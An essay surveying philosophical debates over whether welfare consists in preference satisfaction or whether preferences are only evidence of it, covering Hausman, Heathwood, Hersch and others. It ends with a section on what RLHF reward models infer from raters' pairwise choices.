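Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, calls preferences in this sense *total subjective comparative evaluations*. They are comparative because they rank options, whereas someone can want both coffee and tea without ranking them. They are subjective because they rank the options as the person understands them. Most importantly, they are total because they reflect everything the person finds relevant. If Jill ranked her options only by how much she would enjoy them, or only by how much they would benefit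 her uncle, her ranking would be partial. A total ranking needn't be careful, and parts of it may rest on a whim.

Economists seldom list the first step among their axioms, and usually express it by saying that people maximise utility. The second step follows because anything that affected a person's choice without affecting her preferences, beliefs or options would make the prediction unreliable. For example, an economist who knows that Jill prefers the seaside, can afford it and believes the hotel is open could still be wrong about where she will go if he doesn't know about a promise she made.

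Hausman illustrates the fourth step with Abigail, who prefers that the Republicans regain a majority in the Senate. She is rightly convinced that this will not affect her own interests, or even that a Democratic Senate would be better for her. Her preference is neither contradictory nor confused.

This argument differs from the more familiar complaint that people make mistakes. *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (Hausman and McPherson 2009) gives both as reasons to deny that welfare is preference satisfaction. Better information would deal with the mistakes, but it would not answer this argument, because Abigail has no false beliefs to correct.

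### The stranger on the train

A defender of the constitutive view can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth by saying that a Republican majority *would* be better for Abigail, simply because she prefers it. The first three steps show that preferences include concerns for other people and causes. To reach the conclusion, we also have to judge that satisfying such concerns doesn't in itself make a person better off.

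A well-known example from Derek Parfit supports that judgement. A man on a train meets a stranger who is seriously ill. He feels sorry for her and strongly wants her to recover. They never meet again, and she later recovers without his ever hearing about it. His preference is satisfied, but it is hard to believe that his life has gone any better.

Decancq reports that Hausman uses this example and treats it differently from other objections to preference satisfaction theories. If someone's preferences are unstable, inconsistent, antisocial or the result of manipulation, a defender of these theories can replace them with improved ones. But there is nothing wrong with the preference of the man on the train.

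A defender could insist that the recovery does benefit him a little, but this has odd results when we add up people's welfare. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients, Iris and Paul, who need it equally. A hundred people who once read about Iris in a newspaper still hope she gets well, though they will never find out whether she does. If people benefit whenever their wishes are satisfied, treating Iris benefits 101 people and treating Paul benefits one. Iris would then have the stronger claim to the drug because of people whose lives it doesn't affect.

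Decancq says he found Hausman's argument hard to grasp because Hausman never defines precisely what it is for something to be good for a person. That complaint is reasonable in Abigail's case, since she will hear the election result and may be delighted. It has less force in Parfit's case. We can reject the definition "a bird is an animal that flies" by pointing to bats, even if we have no better definition of a bird. Similarly, we can reject a definition of welfare that gives a clearly wrong result, even before we have found the right one.

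### One ranking for two purposes

Economists could perhaps avoid the problem by defining "preference" more narrowly. Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, considers defining it as a ranking by expected benefit to oneself. People would then, by definition, prefer what they believe is best for them, and if their beliefs were correct, preference satisfaction would coincide with welfare. But economists could no longer rely on preferences to predict what people do.

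In an invented example, Hana and Karl each have a dollar, which they can keep or send to the other, and an experimenter triples whatever they send. Neither knows what the other will do. The table shows how much each gains or loses. We assume that money is all that makes the outcome better or worse for them.

| | Hana | Karl | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both send | +$2 | +$2 | +$4 |
| Only Karl sends | +$3 | −$1 | +$2 |
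| Only Hana sends | −$1 | +$3 | +$2 |
| Neither sends | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If Hana's preferences are her ranking of outcomes by benefit to herself, she prefers to keep her dollar whatever Karl does, because she gets $3 instead of $2 if he sends his, and nothing instead of losing $1 if he doesn't. But Hana cares as much about Karl's money as about her own, so she sends her dollar. An economist who used only the first column would have wrongly predicted that she keeps it.

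He would have been right if he had used her total ranking, which follows the last column. But suppose Karl keeps his dollar. Hana ranks this outcome above the one in which neither of them sends anything, even though it leaves her a dollar worse off.

If economists define preference as expected benefit, it no longer determines choice, but if they define it to include everything that matters to a person, it no longer tracks her welfare. They could use two rankings, as Sen proposed, but then they couldn't learn what is best for Hana just by watching her choose.

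In the everyday sense of "prefer", preferences compete with duties. Hugo says he would prefer to stay at home and watch the football, but he has promised to help his brother move house. If welfare were the satisfaction of preferences in this sense, keeping his promise would have to make Hugo worse off, even if it ended a long quarrel with his brother. Hausman accepts that doing the right thing isn't always good for people, but he denies that it must always be bad for those who would prefer to do something else. He concludes that anyone who wants to define welfare by preference should use total preferences.

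Lehtinen (2013), in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, agrees that game theorists need rankings that take into account everything that might motivate the players, and notes that several had said so before Hausman. But he doubts that the word "preference" always fits such rankings. In an example of Sen's, an airline passenger lowers his window shade so that the person next to him can play a silly computer game. Hausman holds that the passenger prefers to lower it, given the courtesy he accepts. Lehtinen finds this implausible and thinks it persuades only people who already believe that preferences are total.

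He may be right about the word, but that wouldn't help someone define welfare. If the passenger prefers to lower the shade, his preference isn't a guide to what is best for him, and if he lowers it against his preference, his choice isn't a guide to what he prefers.

### Does economics need a definition of preference?

Some of Hausman's critics think he was wrong to look for a definition of preference at all. In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), the philosopher of economics Erik Angner argues that economists don't think of preferences as total comparative evaluations and shouldn't start. He points out that the economists who built the standard theory after the Second World War treated preferences as a starting point and refused to explain where they came from. He also thinks cognitive science has fairly conclusively refuted the idea that people form preferences by weighing all the relevant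 considerations. His more fundamental objection is that economic theory doesn't need an explicit definition of preference, though he grants that Hausman has provided a useful model of the theory.

Hausman answers that most of these criticisms attack a view he doesn't hold, though he admits that some of his wording invited them. A total ranking is the opposite of a partial one, so calling Jill's ranking total implies nothing about how hastily or carefully she arrived at it. He agrees that nobody could rank all the options in the world consistently. Economists idealise when they assume that people do, and the idealisation works tolerably well for someone who has narrowed her choice to a few cars. Hausman also thinks that some of the post-war economists, including Samuelson, misdescribed what economists do.

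Even if Angner is right about definitions, he must still accept Hausman's conclusion about welfare. If "preference" gets its meaning from its role in economic theory, then preferences, together with beliefs and constraints, must determine choice. Whatever preferences turn out to be, they must therefore reflect everything else that influences people's choices, including concern for others.

Guala defines a preference in non-psychological terms, as a disposition to choose that depends on beliefs and can have many different causes. For example, after a pepperoni pizza makes Tony ill, he refuses pepperoni three times, first from a gut reaction, then because he remembers the illness and decides against it, and finally out of habit. Guala counts this as one preference with three causes. He also attributes preferences to committees and to hermit crabs, which are more reluctant to leave a good shell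 than a poor one when they get an electric shock.

Hausman has accepted this wider sense, which makes it even harder to define welfare as preference satisfaction. In one of Guala's examples, a university hiring committee prefers Dr Smith to Dr Jones by two votes to one. If Smith gets the job, this preference is satisfied, but the committee has no life of its own that could go better. Smith and her students may be better off, but not because the committee's preference was satisfied. A defender of the constitutive view therefore has to say which preferences count towards welfare, and why.

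### Better information and better motives

Most defenders accept that some preferences don't count and have proposed several ways to pick out the ones that do. The man on the train is a good test of these proposals, and so is a passenger on a sinking ship who gives his place in the lifeboat to someone else's child.

Informed preference theories don't help in either case. The man on the train knows the stranger is ill, and a full medical report might make him want her recovery even more. The passenger knows he is going to drown. His preference is informed, total and consistent, so a theory that counts all such preferences implies that drowning is better for him than getting into the boat, and therefore that he makes no sacrifice.

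Information may not settle cases in which preferences change, either. At twenty, Lena wanted to be a poet and dreaded becoming an accountant. At fifty she is an accountant and thinks that poetry would have bored her. We can suppose that she knew at twenty what both careers involve, and even that she would come to like accountancy if she took it up. Her life has gone badly by the preferences she had at twenty and well by those she has at fifty. Neither preference rests on an error that we could correct, so Hausman may concede too much when he allows that improved preferences can deal with instability.

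John Harsanyi also proposed a moral restriction. Fumagalli reports that Harsanyi wanted to exclude "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". Suppose Ivo envies his neighbour's roses and wants them to die. Harsanyi would give this wish no weight when working out what is best for society.

We might ignore Ivo's wish because the death of the roses would do him no good, or because society shouldn't count a benefit he gets out of malice. The second reason is about fairness or morality, and it leaves open whether he would benefit. Some philosophers therefore object to including Harsanyi's restriction in a theory of welfare, since what is good for a person is a separate question from what is morally good. The restriction doesn't exclude kindness, so it allows the preferences of both the man on the train and the passenger on the sinking ship.

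### Preferences about one's own life

A more promising revision is to count only self-regarding preferences, those a person has about her own life. The stranger's recovery isn't part of the man's life, so it no longer counts as a benefit to him. For the woman who nurses her neighbour, we would set aside her wish for his recovery and keep her wishes for rest and sunshine, which favour the seaside. This fits her own opinion of what would do her more good.

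It is hard to say which preferences are self-regarding. We might count a preference if what is wanted couldn't happen without the person who wants it, which is roughly the test the philosopher Mark Overvold proposed in 1980. The stranger could recover even if the man on the train had never existed, so the test excludes his wish. But the woman may want her neighbour to recover and also want to be the one who looks after him. Her looking after him can't happen without her, so this second preference passes the test, even though she may have it because he trusts nobody else.

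The test also excludes too much. A father may care more about his children's happiness than about anything that happens to him. They could be happy without him, so the test excludes his wish for their happiness. Yet many people would say his life goes worse if his children are miserable.

We could instead sort preferences by motive and count only what a person wants for her own sake. The woman wants to nurse for her neighbour's sake, so we would exclude her preference. But it is hard to explain what "for her own sake" means except as "for her own good". If we have to know which preferences aim at a person's good before we can tell what her good consists in, the definition is circular.

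The theorist still needs a notion of welfare even if, as a defender might suggest, the woman sorts her own preferences. We ask her what she would want if she were thinking only of her own good, and she says the seaside. Her answer is a judgement, and she could get it wrong. If the rest and the pleasure are what would make it correct, then her welfare consists in those things. The alternative is that only her preference makes it correct, but then she can only work out what would be good for her by asking what she wants when she thinks about her own good.

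Preference may still be connected to welfare. Perhaps we can't fully understand what it is to want something for oneself without the idea of one's own good, or the other way around. But someone who says this is no longer defining welfare by preference.

### Asking a better-informed self

The last repair replaces the person's own preferences with those of an ideal adviser. The philosopher Peter Railton developed a well-known version in the 1980s. We ask what a person would want *for herself as she actually is* if she had full information and thought perfectly clearly. Fumagalli notes that even some critics consider this better than asking what the improved person would want for herself. A fully informed Lena would have no use for a careers adviser, but she might want the actual Lena to see one.

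An ideal adviser can also compare Lena's possible lives without favoring her preferences at twenty or at fifty, but the adviser needs some basis for the comparison. If the adviser still loves poetry best, or has come to love accountancy best, the problem of changed preferences returns.

The adviser doesn't solve the problem of self-sacrifice either. A perfectly informed adviser who shares the values of the passenger in the lifeboat may want him to give up his seat, because a child's life is at stake. To learn what is best *for the passenger*, we have to tell the adviser to consider only the passenger's good. The adviser then needs a notion of that good, just as the woman did when we asked her to sort her preferences.

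The philosopher Alexander Sarch has pointed out that an account of welfare based on a fully informed adviser is not illuminating if the adviser's information includes the true theory of welfare. The account then defines what is good for a person as what someone who knew what was good for her would want for her.

### Adding up what a person wants

The philosopher Chris Heathwood has defended the idea that getting what we want is what makes our lives go well, and he does not restrict this to informed or self-regarding wants. His theory is usually called a desire theory. A preference ranks whole options, whereas Heathwood considers each thing a person wants, how strongly she wants it and whether she gets it, and adds up the results over her life.

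This gives Heathwood a good answer to the problem of mistakes. If Omar is a vegetarian and takes the beef pie by accident, he gets the pie he wanted, which is good for him in one respect. But eating it frustrates a much stronger desire not to eat meat. As Fumagalli explains, Heathwood can therefore say that satisfying an ill-informed desire makes a person worse off overall, while appealing only to desires that person actually has.

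In 2011 Heathwood used the same idea to explain self-sacrifice. By giving up his seat, the passenger gets what he wants most at that moment. If he stayed in the boat, he would live for perhaps forty more years and get thousands of things he would come to want. Satisfying one very strong desire now may benefit him less than satisfying all those later ones, so he can do what he prefers, with full knowledge, and still make a sacrifice.

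Heathwood can deal with some changes in preference by counting a desire only while the person has it. Lena's youthful wish to be a poet at fifty then has no bearing on how well she is doing at fifty, because she no longer has it. This seems right for Lena, who changed her mind freely. It seems less plausible for someone who stopped wanting an education because nobody would give her one, since it would seem to imply that her life went better as she learned to want less.

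The case of the stranger on the train calls for a further restriction, since the man may still want her to recover on the day that she does. In 2006 Heathwood argued for a version of the desire theory in which a person benefits when she wants something and believes that she has it. The stranger's recovery then doesn't benefit the man until he hears about it, which is plausible, but a false report would benefit him just as much. Heathwood argued that the best desire theory, understood in this way, is the same as the best form of hedonism.

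Heathwood later distinguished two senses of "want". In one sense, a person wants anything she is disposed to try to get, for whatever reason. In the other, she wants only what she is genuinely attracted to. Someone who goes to a dull meeting out of duty wants to go only in the first sense. Heathwood thinks only desires in the second sense matter for welfare.

These replies make a strong case that desire has something to do with welfare, but they don't save the definition that Hausman criticizes. Total preferences belong with the first sense of "want", since they include every reason a person has for choosing. Heathwood also gives up the claim that whatever a person prefers is better for her, as his treatment of the lifeboat shows. To compare one strong desire now with thousands of later ones, he needs to know how strong each is, on a scale that stays the same for forty years. A preference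 ordering gives only the passenger's ranking of his options, with giving up his seat at the top.

### Fumagalli's defence

Fumagalli stays closer to economics. He answers objections to informed preference theories, including Hausman and McPherson's claim that a person's preferring x to y never makes x better for her, whatever conditions we put on her preferences.

Fumagalli first replies that the theory allows for much of what its critics believe about welfare. When we think about what makes a life good, we think of friendship and health more readily than satisfied preferences. He distinguishes *intermediate* constituents of welfare from *fundamental* ones. Friendship may be good for someone in itself, not just as a means, while being good for her *because* she has an informed preference for it. A defender can therefore agree with the critic about which things are good for people and disagree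 only about why.

That answers critics who think a preference theorist must regard friendship as a mere means. It doesn't help with the stranger on the train, because there the critic denies that the stranger's recovery is one of the things that are good for the man.

In his second reply, Fumagalli accepts that philosophers disagree about people who never learn that their preferences are satisfied, and about preferences that seem unrelated to a person's own welfare, but he argues that these disagreements don't justify scepticism about the whole theory. In many cases nobody disagrees, because people often want things for their own lives and find out whether they have got them. He thinks most of the contested cases are hard because the cases themselves are complex, and that every other theory of welfare has contested cases too. Defenders of informed preferences can also take different positions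 on these cases. One might exclude the wish for the stranger's recovery, while another might accept that its satisfaction benefits the man.

This is a fair warning against rejecting a theory over one awkward example, since hedonists and objective list theorists have awkward examples too. But parents, voters and donors act out of concern for others every day, and economists' concept of preference has to include that concern to predict what they do. The uncontested cases don't favour Fumagalli's view over its rivals either. When Jill prefers a banana for her own breakfast and is better off for having it, a hedonist can explain the benefit by her enjoyment.

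The freedom to take different positions also creates a problem. Fumagalli marks with an asterisk those informed preferences, if any, whose satisfaction we can plausibly take to constitute welfare, and he accepts that a preference can be informed and consistent without qualifying. So we need some other way to decide whether the wish for the stranger's recovery qualifies. If we exclude it because the recovery does the man no good, we are using a judgement about his welfare to choose the preferences that are supposed to define it. Fumagalli would not be troubled by this, because he thinks "welfare" is partly an evaluative word and any account of it will rest on evaluative assumptions. He may well be right, but then we are excluding the stranger's recovery on the basis of assumptions that don't come from the man's preferences.

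Fumagalli also denies that defenders must settle on a single conception of preference. Different conceptions may suit different models and policies, so an economist could use total preferences to predict how much people will give to famine relief and a narrower kind to judge how well their lives are going. This is consistent with Hausman's dilemma, which applies only to someone who uses one ranking for both purposes. But a utility function estimated from people's donations represents their total preferences. Before an economist can use it in a social welfare function, she has to work out how much of each donation people made for their own good.

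## Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman and McPherson think economists can keep using preferences to judge how well people's lives are going, as long as they treat preferences only as evidence. On their proposal, welfare economics need only assume that people's preferences reliably indicate what benefits them when they are concerned with their own interests and judge those interests reasonably well.

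Hausman and McPherson call this a partial defence. It gives up the claim that preferring something makes it good for a person, so economists no longer have to choose between philosophical theories of welfare. Hedonists and objective list theorists can both learn from the same choices. For a hedonist, who thinks welfare is pleasure, Jill's choice of a banana over an apple is a sign that she will enjoy it more. For an objective list theorist, who thinks welfare consists in goods such as health and friendship, a man's choice of a flat near his friends is a sign that he will see more of them.

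### Three conditions

The philosopher Gil Hersch (2015), in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, takes three conditions from Hausman's later work and illustrates them with a glass of poison. A woman has a drink in front of her that contains arsenic. Her choice is evidence of what is good for her if it meets all three conditions:

1. *She has true beliefs about her options.* This fails if she doesn't know what arsenic is and thinks the drink is harmless.
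2. *She is a competent judge of what is good for her.* This fails if she knows that the drink would kill her but is in such distress that she wrongly thinks death would be better for her.
3. *Her choice aims at her own good.* This fails if she drinks it because nothing else will convince the authorities that there is arsenic in the water supply of millions of people.

If all three conditions hold, she leaves the glass alone. In each of the other cases she drinks it, and someone who records only her choice can't tell which condition has failed.

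The third condition excludes more than altruistic choices. Hersch also applies it to a smoker who knows she could quit and correctly judges that she would be better off if she did, but keeps smoking out of weakness of will. Her choice doesn't aim at her own good, even though she isn't making a sacrifice for anyone.

### How much a choice tells us

We judge how strongly a choice supports a conclusion about welfare by comparing how often people choose an option when it is better for them with how often they choose it when it is worse.

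In a hypothetical example, 200 people each choose between two flats, x and y. Flat x is better for 100 of them and worse for the other 100, so before we see a person's choice, the probability that x is better for them is 50%. The table shows two ways the group might choose.

| | Choose x when it is better | Choose x when it is worse | Probability that x is better for someone who chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
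| Good judges | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| People whose choice doesn't depend on which is better | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 70 of 140, or 50% |

In the first row, learning that someone chose x raises the probability that x is better for her from 50% to 80%. In the second row, the probability stays at 50% even though most people choose x, because they are equally likely to choose it whether or not it is better for them.

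The general rule, which follows from Bayes' theorem, is

odds after the choice = odds before × (rate when x is better ÷ rate when x is worse).

The ratio of the two rates is 80 to 20, or 4, for the good judges and 1 for the others. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds.

The starting odds matter too. If medical research gave only a 10% chance that a treatment was better for a patient than doing nothing, the odds would be 1 to 9. A good judge's choice of the treatment would raise them to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. So we can count her choice as evidence and still think she has probably chosen badly. Someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfying actual preferences can't consistently think both.

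The three conditions often hold for some people but not others. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, discusses firms that enrol employees in a retirement plan unless they opt out. Many employees have no settled preference about retirement plans and go along with the default. Suppose half of a firm's employees correctly work out whether the plan is better for them and act on it, while the other half stay in because that takes no effort. Then everyone for whom the plan is better stays in, and so do half of those for whom it is worse. If the plan was initially as likely to be better for an employee as worse, the fact that she stayed in raises the probability that it is better for her to two-thirds. Opting out is conclusive evidence that the plan is worse for her, because nobody who would benefit opts out. If employees had to sign up instead, signing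 up would be conclusive evidence that the plan is better for them, and staying out would be weak evidence that it is worse.

### Learning to want less

*Adaptive preferences* are preferences that people form by adjusting to what they can get. Hersch cites Sen's cases of a destitute beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife, all of whom might judge that their lives are going well. If they have stopped wanting what they can't have, most of their remaining preferences may be satisfied.

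In a hypothetical village where girls could not go to school, the government offers free evening classes to adult women, and 70% decline. If the women stopped wanting an education because they couldn't have one, their answers may depend on their childhood rather than on what the classes would do for them now. If so, women who would benefit decline at the same 70% rate as women who wouldn't, and a refusal is no evidence that a woman is better off without the classes.

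It is no evidence that she would be better off with them, either. She may have poor eyesight, or need the evening to rest. Once we discount her refusal, the odds are the same as before we asked, and we need to find out more about her life. We may also have reasons to respect her answer that don't depend on whether it is good for her. Her other preferences may still be good evidence. For example, she may know exactly which vegetables to grow, because she has always been free to choose them.

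Asking a woman how satisfied she is doesn't solve the problem. Sen's cases are about people's judgements of their own lives, which can adapt as easily as their choices do. If she declines the classes and also says she is content, both may result from the same adjustment, so her report may not be independent evidence that she is well off.

### Products that exploit a bias

A company can increase its sales by making a product better for its customers, or by getting more people to buy a product that is bad for them. Hausman calls marketing "the home of nudging". Nudging means steering people's choices without removing options or changing incentives much.

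A hypothetical app offers a free trial and then charges a monthly fee. At first, 60% of people who would benefit from a subscription keep it, as do 15% of those who wouldn't. The company then makes the subscription renew automatically and hides the button for cancelling. Now 90% of those who would benefit keep it, as do 75% of those who wouldn't.

| | Keep it when it is better | Keep it when it is worse | Subscribers per 200 people | Probability that it is better for a subscriber |
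|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | 60% | 15% | 75 | 80% |
| After the redesign | 90% | 75% | 165 | 55% |

The number of subscribers more than doubles after the redesign, but the app isn't worth the fee for most of the new subscribers. An economist who takes every subscription as a sign of benefit would conclude that the redesign helped many more people than it did.

A choice can even be evidence of harm. A lender might advertise mainly to people who underestimate how long they will take to repay. If a loan would benefit half of potential borrowers and harm the other half, and 30% of the first group take it but 60% of the second do, then the probability that the loan is good for someone falls from 50% to 33% once we learn that they took it. To find this out, we need to know how the lender finds its customers and what happens to them afterwards, which sales figures don't show.

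### What the view saves of cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysts add up what people would be willing to pay for a policy. Hausman and McPherson think these totals can still help governments promote welfare, provided people's preferences are good evidence of their welfare.

A footbridge is a favourable case for using preferences as evidence of welfare, because residents walk to work every day, know how long it takes, and want the time for themselves. If a resident would pay $50 a year for a bridge that saves her ten minutes a day, that is a good sign that she would be better off with the bridge, even after paying. The council doesn't have to know whether she would spend the ten minutes sleeping, reading or talking to her children, or which theory explains why that would be good for her.

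The same resident might pay $20 a year to preserve a forest that she will never visit. If she would pay for the sake of the forest or of future generations, her willingness to pay is not evidence that the forest's survival benefits her, so on the evidential view the council cannot count it as a benefit to her. The forest may still be well worth saving, but the council has to justify saving it by considering the forest itself and the people who will use it.

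On this view, analysts also must not rely on willingness to pay when people are bad judges of what they would gain. Sunstein (2013) imagines a poor woman called Andrews who isn't willing to pay $600 for health insurance. The insurance would greatly improve her chronic back problem and make her life much better, even after she paid the $600. An analyst who went by her willingness to pay would conclude that the insurance isn't worth its price to her.

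Even when all three conditions hold, the council can't measure the gain in welfare by adding up what residents would pay, because a dollar may matter more to one person than to another, as with Clara and Leo.

Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, goes further and argues that we have little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare. This is harder to accept in the case of Broome's farmers. Their opposition to the flood works was poor evidence of what was good for them, but it still gave a democratic government a reason not to build. Hersch, too, treats carrying out the people's will and promoting their welfare as separate aims.

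### Reliable enough, and better than what?

In *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015), Alexander Sarch argues that the defence is unfinished because someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are sufficiently reliable evidence of welfare, or are in some other sense the best evidence we have.

People can be reasonably good judges of what is better for them without their preferences being strong evidence of it. People who choose correctly 55% of the time might count as reasonably good judges, and so might people who choose correctly 95% of the time. If two options are equally likely to be better, a choice by someone in the first group raises the probability that she has chosen the better one only to 55%, which is a poor basis for a large public programme. Reliable preferences also aren't necessarily the best evidence.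 If patients choose the better of two treatments 80% of the time and a diagnostic test identifies it 95% of the time, a health service that wants to know which treatment is better for someone should give more weight to the test.

Hersch concentrates on comparing choices with other measures of welfare. Governments can ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, or look at life expectancy, literacy and how much people eat. Like choices, these measures are good evidence only under certain conditions. A survey of life satisfaction, for example, is good evidence only if people are competent judges of how their lives are going. Sometimes they clearly aren't. In one experiment Hersch cites, people who had just found a dime on a copy machine reported being much happier with their lives as a whole. But people are often competent judges, and then whatever justifies an economist in relying on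 choices seems to justify relying on the survey as well.

Having no reason to trust one measure of welfare over another does no harm when the measures agree, but income and happiness surveys may disagree. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer people tend to be happier than poorer people in the same country, but that the link between income and happiness is much weaker, if it exists at all, across countries or within one country over time. Other economists dispute this. If Easterlin is right, a government that measures welfare by income, and so by how far people can satisfy their preferences, will give economic growth a high priority, while one that relies on happiness surveys may not. Hersch argues that the evidential view gives us no reason to trust one measure over the other, because its defenders want to avoid relying on the theories of welfare that might settle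 the question.

The calculation with the flats suggests that we can resolve a disagreement between two measures if we know how reliable each one is. Suppose people's choices favour a policy by a ratio of 4, a survey counts against it by the same ratio, and the two measures go wrong independently. They then cancel out, and the probability that the policy is better is 50%. If the survey instead gives the right answer 90% of the time, it counts against the policy by a ratio of 9, and the probability falls to 31%. But to find out how reliable each measure is, we have to test it on cases where we already know what was better for people.

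### Platitudes about what is good for people

Hausman accepts that economists can't treat preferences as evidence of welfare without some idea of what is good for people. He thinks they can get this idea from platitudes, such as that enjoyment contributes to a person's welfare and illness diminishes it. People can accept these platitudes even if they disagree about what welfare consists in.

The evidential view changes the economist's job. In *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* (2022), Hausman observes that by identifying welfare with preference satisfaction, economists could leave it to individuals to determine what makes them better or worse off. If preferences are only evidence of welfare, economists need their own opinions about this, if only to decide when to trust the individuals.

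Hersch raises the worry that platitudes would make choices redundant as evidence of welfare. If it is a platitude that illness is bad for people, we can know that without watching them avoid it. If no platitude applies, we can't check whether people are choosing well. But some platitudes are about what people know, for example that adults usually know which fruit they like. We have no platitude about whether a banana or an apple would be better for Jill's breakfast, but the one about adults and fruit gives us a reason to trust her choice.

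Hersch's sympathetic reading is similar. Economists use clear cases to learn when people choose well, and then trust them in similar cases where no platitude applies, such as whether school uniforms should be cotton or polyester. He grants this step for the sake of argument. But the cases in which everyone agrees about what is better are often easy for the chooser too. Almost everyone who recognises a glass of arsenic avoids it, but we can't infer from this how well they choose pensions. If we estimate people's reliability from the easy cases, we will probably overestimate it in the hard ones.

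Hausman's recent work relies on platitudes even more. According to Infante and colleagues, his 2012 book endorsed correcting errors of reasoning in people's preferences. By 2022 he had accepted their criticism that this can mean inventing a preference where none exists. His example is Mary, a borderline diabetic who has two helpings of chocolate mousse at a dinner party and regrets it the next morning. Hausman thinks we can call the second helping a mistake without finding out which of her preferences is the true one, because we could expect it to harm her, given what we know about diet and health.

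Hausman defends placing fruit more prominently in a cafeteria on the same grounds. Fruit is healthier than mousse, health is good for people, and mousse has no generally important advantage over fruit. He admits that such generalisations "dodge all the hard questions" about what welfare consists in, but he thinks they are enough to justify moving the fruit.

These generalisations are probably good enough for the cafeteria's decision, but partly because so little is at stake. The third is more contestable than it looks, since people eat mousse for the pleasure, and on a hedonist theory pleasure is the only thing that is good for them in itself. Deciding whether a particular diner is better off with fruit would mean weighing her pleasure now against her health later. The cafeteria doesn't have to do this, because anyone who wants the mousse can still take it. Hausman says that such generalisations,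 which often lack rigorous testing, are a questionable basis for coercion.

A government can't always leave people free to choose the other option. Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, points out that a health minister may need to know only which health policies work best, but a prime minister has to divide money between health, education and defence. If she wants to base this division partly on how much each contributes to people's lives, she needs to compare their effects on welfare as a whole. It is a platitude that health and education are good for people, but no platitude settles how much health is worth giving up for a better education. Hersch thinks she can use Hausman's approach at most to rule out some policies.

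Economists don't need a complete theory of welfare when one option is clearly better on every plausible theory, or when they have good reason to think that people know better than economists what is good for them. They do need one, or at least some controversial judgements about welfare, when they have to weigh one kind of good against another and the evidence from people's preferences is weak or conflicts with other evidence.

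Hersch proposes a compromise for policymakers, without claiming that it is the true theory of welfare. It is meant to satisfy the central commitment of each of the three main families of theories. He compares this to choosing a sport for three friends to watch. If one loves ball games, another dislikes physical contact, and the third wants teams, they can watch volleyball. Hersch counts something towards a person's welfare only if she experiences it, endorses it, and it really happens. On this account, the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit the man on the train, because he never experiences it, and a pleasant delusion doesn't benefit anyone, because what it represents isn't real.

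The compromise gives policymakers a common standard, but it can conflict with the platitudes. The contented housewife in Sen's example experiences her life as it really is and endorses it. The compromise therefore implies that her restricted life is good for her, unless endorsement has to meet some further test, such as whether she would still endorse her life if she were offered a different one.

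## What AI reward models learn from human preferences

Developers of AI chatbots also collect evidence about what people prefer. In a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers to the same question. A program called a reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a number, its reward. The developers then train the chatbot to write answers that get high rewards.

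### Turning choices into rewards

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a higher reward than answer B, and call the gap between the two rewards d. The probability that a rater chooses A is then

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952. The right-hand side is the logistic function of d, which is 50% when d is zero and rises towards 100% as d grows. Developers train the reward model to give the highest possible probability to the choices the raters made. It can then score answers that no rater has seen.

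We can also use the formula to get from choices to rewards. Rearranging it gives

d = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If 75% of raters choose A, the odds are 3 to 1, and the gap is ln 3, or about 1.1.

Rewards of 1.1 and 0 fit these choices, and so do 101.1 and 100. But 2.2 and 0 don't, because a gap of 2.2 would mean that 90% of raters choose A. So the size of the gap is meaningful, unlike the gaps between ordinal utilities. It reflects how often people choose one answer over another, whereas gaps in expectational utility reflect which gambles a person would accept.

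The formula also limits which combinations of preferences a reward model can represent. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the two reward gaps add up to 2.2, so 90% should prefer A to C. If 75% instead prefer C to A, the choices form a cycle, and the reward model fits them best by giving all three answers the same reward. It then predicts an even split for every pair, which is wrong each time.

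### What a gap of 1.1 can mean

The table shows four invented cases in which 100 raters compare two answers.

| What the raters think | Choose A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 75 are certain that A is better, and 25 are certain that B is | 75% | 1.1 |
| All of them lean slightly towards A, and each would choose it three times out of four | 75% | 1.1 |
| B has a spelling mistake, which 99 of them notice, and the answers are otherwise the same | 99% | 4.6 |
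| B fails to mention that a symptom needs an ambulance, and most of them miss this | 60% | 0.4 |

The reward model can't distinguish the first two cases, although the difference may matter a great deal to users. In the first case, a quarter of users may be much worse off with A, and training the chatbot to prefer A ignores them. In the second, A suits everyone fairly well.

In the last two cases, the gap for the spelling mistake is eleven times as large as the gap for the missing warning. Raters agree about the spelling mistake because it is easy to see. But a user with the symptom could die without the warning, while the spelling mistake would hardly affect her. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much more one answer benefits people than the other.

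The difference between two options' rewards doesn't measure how strongly raters prefer one to the other unless we know how reliably they choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general model, which AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures the person's reliability. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β increases she comes closer to always choosing the option with the highest utility. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula, which predicts that 75% of raters will choose A if its utility is about 1.1 higher than B's. With β = 2, a gap of about 0.55 predicts the same 75%, so the same choices could come from careful raters with a weak preference or from less careful raters with a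 stronger one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a more extreme result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. People's observed behaviour fits the absurd hypothesis that they try to frustrate their preferences just as well as it fits the hypothesis that they try to satisfy them. In the formula, reversing the sign of every utility and of β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. We reject the absurd hypothesis because of other things we know about people.

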